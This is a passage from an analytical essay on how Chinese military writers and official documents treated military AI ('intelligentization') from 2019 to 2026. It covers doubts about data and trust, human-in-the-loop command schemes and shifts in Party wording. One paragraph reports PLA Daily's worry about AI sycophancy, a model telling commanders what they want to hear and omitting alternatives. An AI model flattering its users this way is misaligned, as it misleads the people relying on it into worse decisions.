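Some PLA authors doubted that new theories of any sort were reaching the troops. Hu Jian, who had long worked on exercises, complained in the same issue of *PLA Daily* that new operational theories were distorted in training. He wrote that officers had taken ideas from recent foreign wars without asking whether they suited the PLA, which had never fought a typical mechanized war and was still moving from mechanization to informatization. Officers also applied strategic ideas to small units. Troops who played the enemy in brigade exercises told Hu they were confident of winning even after losing their command post, because their units below battalion level could coordinate by themselves. Hu was not writing about AI, but the troops' confidence casts doubt on the idea of winning by paralysing an enemy's "brain".

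In a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick collected more technical doubts. He read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA authors wrote 20 of these, and defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16. Most of the experts he cites thought the United States was ahead.

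Data was a major worry. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the PLA kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. China had not fought a war for more than four decades, so it had little combat data for training AI, and exercises were a poor substitute. Nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and a drone that worked alone might still fail in a swarm. Jamming could cut the links to drones, and water blocks most communication with unmanned submarines. Authors also worried that commanders would not trust systems that could not explain their recommendations, or would trust them too much.

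Bresnick cautions that many authors had no access to secret programmes, and that those who did could not write about them. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, since open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but an engineer who calls for better sensors may just want funding for them. His search terms paired AI with deterrence, nuclear weapons and strategic stability as well as with weapons in general, which probably brought in more authors worried about escalation.

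The study is now best read as history, because the newest articles it covers date from December 2022 and some writers' view that AI could not reason beyond mathematical calculation is out of date. The shortage of combat data remains, since only a war would supply such data.

### What *PLA Daily* emphasized by late 2026

Enthusiasm for AI grew in the following years, as did insistence on human command. At the end of 2024 *PLA Daily* favoured a model in which people plan and AI carries out the plan, according to The Week (2025). A 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks drew on more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published since January 2018. It found 45 articles from 2018 stating outright that a human commander must have the final say when forces use AI, and 153 from 2025. The number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, which explains most of the increase.

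In April 2026, after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, a *PLA Daily* commentary called AI-driven warfare a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster. According to Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, the commentary claimed that this was the first war to use AI throughout the cycle of operations, from intelligence to damage assessment. *PLA Daily* has also warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The South China Morning Post reported the PLA newspaper's concern that such a model would confirm a commander's prejudices and leave out alternatives. This concern differs from those in Bresnick's articles because a sycophantic model can lead to a worse decision even when a person still makes it.

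Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng brought many of these themes together in *PLA Daily* on 12 November 2026. They describe three stages. An army first adds AI to its existing structure, then rebuilds its command and organization around AI, and finally has a combat system that can sense, make decisions and improve itself. People move from approving each action to supervising, and possibly out of the loop altogether. Sheng and colleagues still want people to keep ultimate control. Commanders would set rules of engagement and limits of authority in advance, and large numbers of "micro decision centres" would act within them.

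Theorists in 2019 had argued about whether people or machines would make decisions. In this scheme, people decide before the battle and machines decide during it. This is more workable, but commanders must foresee the situations in which their rules will apply, and the same essay says preset plans cannot cope with drone swarms.

The argument from human creativity has also weakened. On 24 November Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng wrote that the art of command need no longer depend on the sudden insight of a few geniuses, because AI could draw lessons from past wars and exercises and share them with every commander. They still reserved strategic judgement, the weighing of values and creative thinking for people. A *PLA Daily* essay of 3 December added ultimate responsibility to that list. This may prove the most durable reason for keeping people in command, because a court martial cannot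 punish a machine, however capable it is.

Sheng and colleagues also propose safeguards against AI whose reasoning nobody can follow. The PLA would have to test a system's stability before using it, trace how it produced its recommendations and place human reviewers in the chain of decisions. When the system's confidence was low, it would hand the decision to a person. This takes up some of the time AI was meant to save, and it works only if the system can detect its own uncertainty. A week earlier, a *PLA Daily* essay of 5 November had argued that AI embeds uncertainty in every link of the command chain, in less visible forms, rather than removing it.

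## How the official wording changed from 2019 to 2026

After 2017, officials kept the word 智能化 (intelligentization) but changed the words around it several times. These are the main versions, with fairly literal English:

| Date | Text | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Defence white paper | 智能化战争初现端倪 | intelligentized war is showing its first signs |
| October 2020 | Communiqué of the 19th Central Committee's Fifth Plenum | 加快机械化信息化智能化融合发展 | accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization |
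| October 2022 | 20th Party Congress report | 坚持机械化信息化智能化融合发展 | persist in the integrated development of the three |
| October 2022 | The same report | 加快无人智能作战力量发展 | accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces |
| October 2022 | The same report | 研究掌握信息化智能化战争特点规律 | study and master the features and laws of informatized and intelligentized warfare |
| October 2025 and March 2026 | Recommendations for, and outline of, the 15th Five-Year Plan | 加快机械化信息化智能化融合发展; 构建智能化军事体系 | accelerate the integrated development of the three; build an intelligent military system |
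| July 2026 | Xi at a Politburo study session | 逐步构建智能化军事体系 | gradually build an intelligent military system |

### From the white paper to "integrated development"

The white paper of 24 July 2019 repeated the 2015 edition's judgement that war was changing ever faster into informatized war, and added that intelligentized war was "on the horizon", in the usual English translation. The Chinese suggests that the beginnings of such a war are already visible, as does the Japanese translation by Yatsuzuka Masaaki of the National Institute for Defense Studies. Yatsuzuka argued in *中国の国防白書 2019 と智能化戦争* (八塚 2019) that the PLA would not have put the term in a white paper without some consensus on preparing for intelligentized war. He was less sure that anyone had worked out how it differed from informatized war or what the PLA should do about it. He also saw China as following the United States and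 Russia, whose robotics plans of 2013 and 2014 *PLA Daily* had cited as a warning.

The formula that joins all three stages came fifteen months later. Chai and Hsieh trace it to the October 2020 communiqué of the Fifth Plenum (full meeting) of the 19th Central Committee, which linked it to a goal for 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary. Elsewhere in the article, they reverse the order and describe the 2019 white paper as following the leadership's decision on integration. The document they cite is from 2020, so October 2020 is the safer date for the first official use, although Xi or the CMC may have used the phrase earlier in a speech.

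The idea behind it was older. In August 2007 Hu Jintao had called for the "composite development" (复合发展) of mechanization and informatization, with mechanization as the foundation and informatization in the lead. Later in 2017, Liu Guozhi, the CMC science official who had welcomed that year's directive within days, extended this idea to AI. He wanted the PLA to build intelligentization on the two earlier stages and use it to raise both to a higher level.

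Integration is partly a way of dealing with old equipment. No army can afford to replace everything at once, so new systems have to work alongside old ones that may be unable to exchange data with them. Chai and Hsieh explain that adding AI to an older vehicle or ship could improve its picture of the battlefield and its aim, while AI in the networks could help process the large volume of data. On 1 December 2020, about a month after the new formula appeared, the defence ministry's website carried an essay on its "essential meaning" by Yuan Yi, Xu Jinhua and Li Zhifei. They listed the benefits of combining the three stages, such as adding their strengths together and using one to make up for the weaknesses of another.

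In November 2020, the ministry's spokesman, Ren Guoqiang, announced that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization and made major progress in informatization, as Xi had demanded in 2017. He reported nothing about merging the two, which Chai and Hsieh took as a sign of difficulty. They may be right, but the omission is weak evidence.

### Did Xi soften the directive in 2022?

In his 2022 congress report, Xi used 坚持 (persist in) instead of 加快 (accelerate) in the integrated formula. He kept "accelerate" for unmanned intelligent combat forces, in a sentence that also covered strategic deterrence, forces for new domains and the network information system.

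The Strategist's *Xi’s CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* (2022), an analysis on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, judged the integrated formula "somewhat more moderate" than the 2017 directive. It also found it curious that Xi still mentioned mechanization, which the PLA was supposed to have completed by 2020. It suggested that some in the PLA might be worried about intelligentization getting ahead of the earlier stages, or that the wording might reflect competition over defence spending. Although it thought this one phrase had become milder, it still took the speech as a sign of a major push towards intelligentization, and it found the 2022 report much more specific about drones than earlier texts.

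Takagi (2022), in *Xi Jinping’s Vision for Artificial Intelligence in the PLA*, a commentary on the Hudson Institute's website, read the same formula as raising the status of intelligentization. Intelligentization had been missing from Xi's 2017 targets for 2020 but joined the other two stages in 2022. Takagi concluded that the leadership had accepted it into national defence policy, and he thought the PLA now meant to pursue all three at once instead of in stages. He argued that unfinished mechanization need not hold AI back, because only a small part of the German army that defeated France in 42 days in 1940 was mechanized, and most of it still depended on horses and foot soldiers. This is a fair point about what a partly modernized army can do, but it does not explain why Xi changed his wording.

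The Strategist treats the 2017 directive as the bolder statement and the 2022 wording as a partial retreat. Takagi does not mention the directive and dates the concept's rapid rise to the 2019 white paper. This is a gap in his account, because the directive was already policy and did not need five years to gain acceptance. A narrower version of his argument works better. By 2022, intelligentization had gone from one item in a long sentence to part of the standard description of how the whole force should modernize, which made it harder to ignore.

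The Strategist's comparison leaves out the years between the two congresses. The integrated formula dates from 2020, when it included "accelerate", and the new element at the 2022 congress was the verb "persist in" (坚持). If caution led to that change, it had apparently passed by October 2025, when "accelerate" returned in the Party's recommendations. A more ordinary explanation is that a congress report reviews existing policies, and 坚持 is the natural verb for continuing one. The Strategist itself described the military section as a stocktake that emphasized continuity.

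Caution may still explain why officials adopted the integrated formula, which would fit the doubts Chinese engineers and officers were expressing about whether military AI would work. But Liu, one of the directive's keenest supporters, had argued in 2017 for developing the three stages together, so the idea did not appeal only to people who wanted to slow down. As for spending, a formula that names all three stages gives the owners of tanks and ships a claim on the budget alongside the developers of drones. But The Strategist offers this explanation only as a possibility and gives no evidence of a dispute.

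On balance, the directive became less focused but remained almost as urgent. An order to accelerate everything gives AI less priority than an order to accelerate intelligentization alone. But in 2022 Xi also told the PLA to speed up the development of unmanned intelligent forces, an instruction an officer could act on more easily than the nine-character phrase of 2017.

### The Five-Year Plan and the Politburo session of July 2026

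The Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) in October 2025, and the legislature adopted the full outline in March 2026. The passages on intelligentization are the same in both. The PLA is to accelerate the integrated development of the three stages, speed up work on unmanned intelligent forces and on ways to counter them, make better use of its data, and build an "intelligent military system" (智能化军事体系). The plan thus applies the word to the military system as a whole, whereas in 2022 Xi had applied "intelligent" and "intelligentized" to particular forces and to a kind of war. The March outline adds a "green channel" to help civilian organizations supply advanced technology to the military.

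*China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026), written for the defence publisher Janes, concluded that the plan prioritizes the PLA's move towards intelligentized warfare. The plan does emphasize AI, unmanned systems and networks, but the term "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争) does not appear in its military chapters, which also call for stronger strategic deterrence forces and upgrades to traditional forces. The plan commits the PLA to building a certain kind of force but does not specify what kind of war it will fight.

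On 30 July 2026, the Politburo held a study session on military modernization, where Xi spoke after a lecture by Sun Zheng of the CMC's Strategic Planning Office. According to CCTV News's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), Xi called for stronger military use of unmanned intelligent technology and deeper use of the network information system, to "gradually" (逐步) build an intelligent military system. The word "gradually" was new; the plan's call to build the system had not included it. CCTV's account of the speech does not contain "accelerate" or the integrated formula.

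The change also appears in Xinhua's English, which Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, quotes as "gradually build an intelligent military system". Chinese state media did not present it as a new policy, though. The broadcaster's explainer, *八一建军节前夕这次集体学习，传递了哪些重要信息？* (2026), placed the new sentence directly after the 2022 one on unmanned intelligent forces, presented both as answers to how the PLA could get better at winning, and did not comment on "gradually". A short English report from Xinhua, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), left out the passage on AI. Xi had begun with the Party's control of the army and the fight against corruption before turning to combat power and AI.

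The word "gradually" is better evidence for The Strategist's idea of caution than anything in the 2022 report. The word would make sense if Xi had come to think that an intelligent military system depended on slow work elsewhere. In the same speech he asked for closer supervision of major projects and realistic testing of what the PLA was building. But a system covering the whole force would take years in any case, and Xi may only have been acknowledging that. He still wanted the PLA to meet its 2027 goal on time and make "decisive progress" towards basic modernization by 2030.

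The session also supports Takagi's reading. If intelligentization had entered defence policy by 2022, a plan to make the whole military system intelligent would be the expected next step. The two readings are compatible if the size of the goal is considered separately from the pace of reaching it. Since 2017 the goal has become larger and more definite, but the pace in the latest text is slower. The evidence for the slower pace is one adverb in a summary of a speech, which is too little to support a firm conclusion.

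The next major Party meeting did not settle the matter. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) gives its dates as 26 to 29 October. (The Fifth Plenum of 2020 was held by the previous Central Committee.) The 2026 meeting was about discipline within the Party. The Chinese text of the communiqué lists "strengthening the modernization of national defence and the armed forces" among the Politburo's work over the past year. At a press conference the next day, officials outlined the plenum's main decision part by part, and no part was about military modernization.

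### The strategic guideline

The PLA's strategic guideline has not officially moved from informatized to intelligentized war. Its last publicly stated aim, from 2015, was to win "informatized local wars". Around January 2019, *PLA Daily* began to refer to a "military strategic guideline for the new era" (新时代军事战略方针). Officials had previously written of a guideline "under the new situation". 八塚 thought the CMC might have adopted a new guideline around then, probably with intelligentized war in mind. This is possible, since guidelines are secret, but the new name refers only to an era, not to a form of war.

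In 2022, Xi told the PLA to study informatized and intelligentized warfare and asked for new "military strategic guidance" (军事战略指导). The Strategist inferred that the leadership had not yet settled on a doctrine for fighting an intelligentized war, and two years later Chai and Hsieh still saw a new guideline only as a future possibility. The Five-Year Plan requires the PLA to follow the new-era guideline but again does not name a type of war. The CMC could have changed the guideline in secret, but PLA authors writing for the public would then have no new official phrase to quote.

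### The wording in *PLA Daily* in autumn 2026

The *PLA Daily* essay of 24 October 2026 that opens with Engels is titled 把握军事智能化发展时与势, roughly "Grasp the Timing and Momentum of Military Intelligentization". The title contains seven of the nine characters of the 2017 directive, the same seven as the headline on Liu's interview nine years earlier. It does not use the integrated formula or the "intelligent military system" of summer 2026. The overlap with the directive may not be a deliberate reference to Xi, since "military intelligentization" has long been an ordinary term, but it shows that the older vocabulary was still in use.

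*军规先于算法* (2026) ("Military Rules Before Algorithms"), a *PLA Daily* essay of 1 October, begins with the 2019 white paper's phrase about intelligentized war "showing its first signs". The newspaper was still using the phrase seven years later, after armies had used AI in several wars. The essay then argues that firearms, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone.

Zhang Xicheng's *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Strive to Be First on the Intelligentization Track"), published on 25 November 2026, neither names Xi nor quotes any of his formulas. Zhang compares preparing for intelligentized war to a quiz question that everyone must answer and that goes to whoever answers first. He warns that an army that is half a beat slow now will hardly get another chance at the overtaking on the bend that Liu hoped for in 2017. This is much more urgent than "gradually". He also complains that some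 units use intelligent equipment with habits from mechanized war, and that without shared data and trained people the best devices are only "technological ornaments". Chai and Hsieh gave much the same reasons for integrated development, a phrase Zhang does not use.

Authors still use the newer formulas. In 2024, for example, *People's Navy* ran a series on "unmanned intelligent combat forces." That phrase refers to something a navy can buy and train with, whereas "integrated development" and "intelligent military system" are harder to write about in specific terms.
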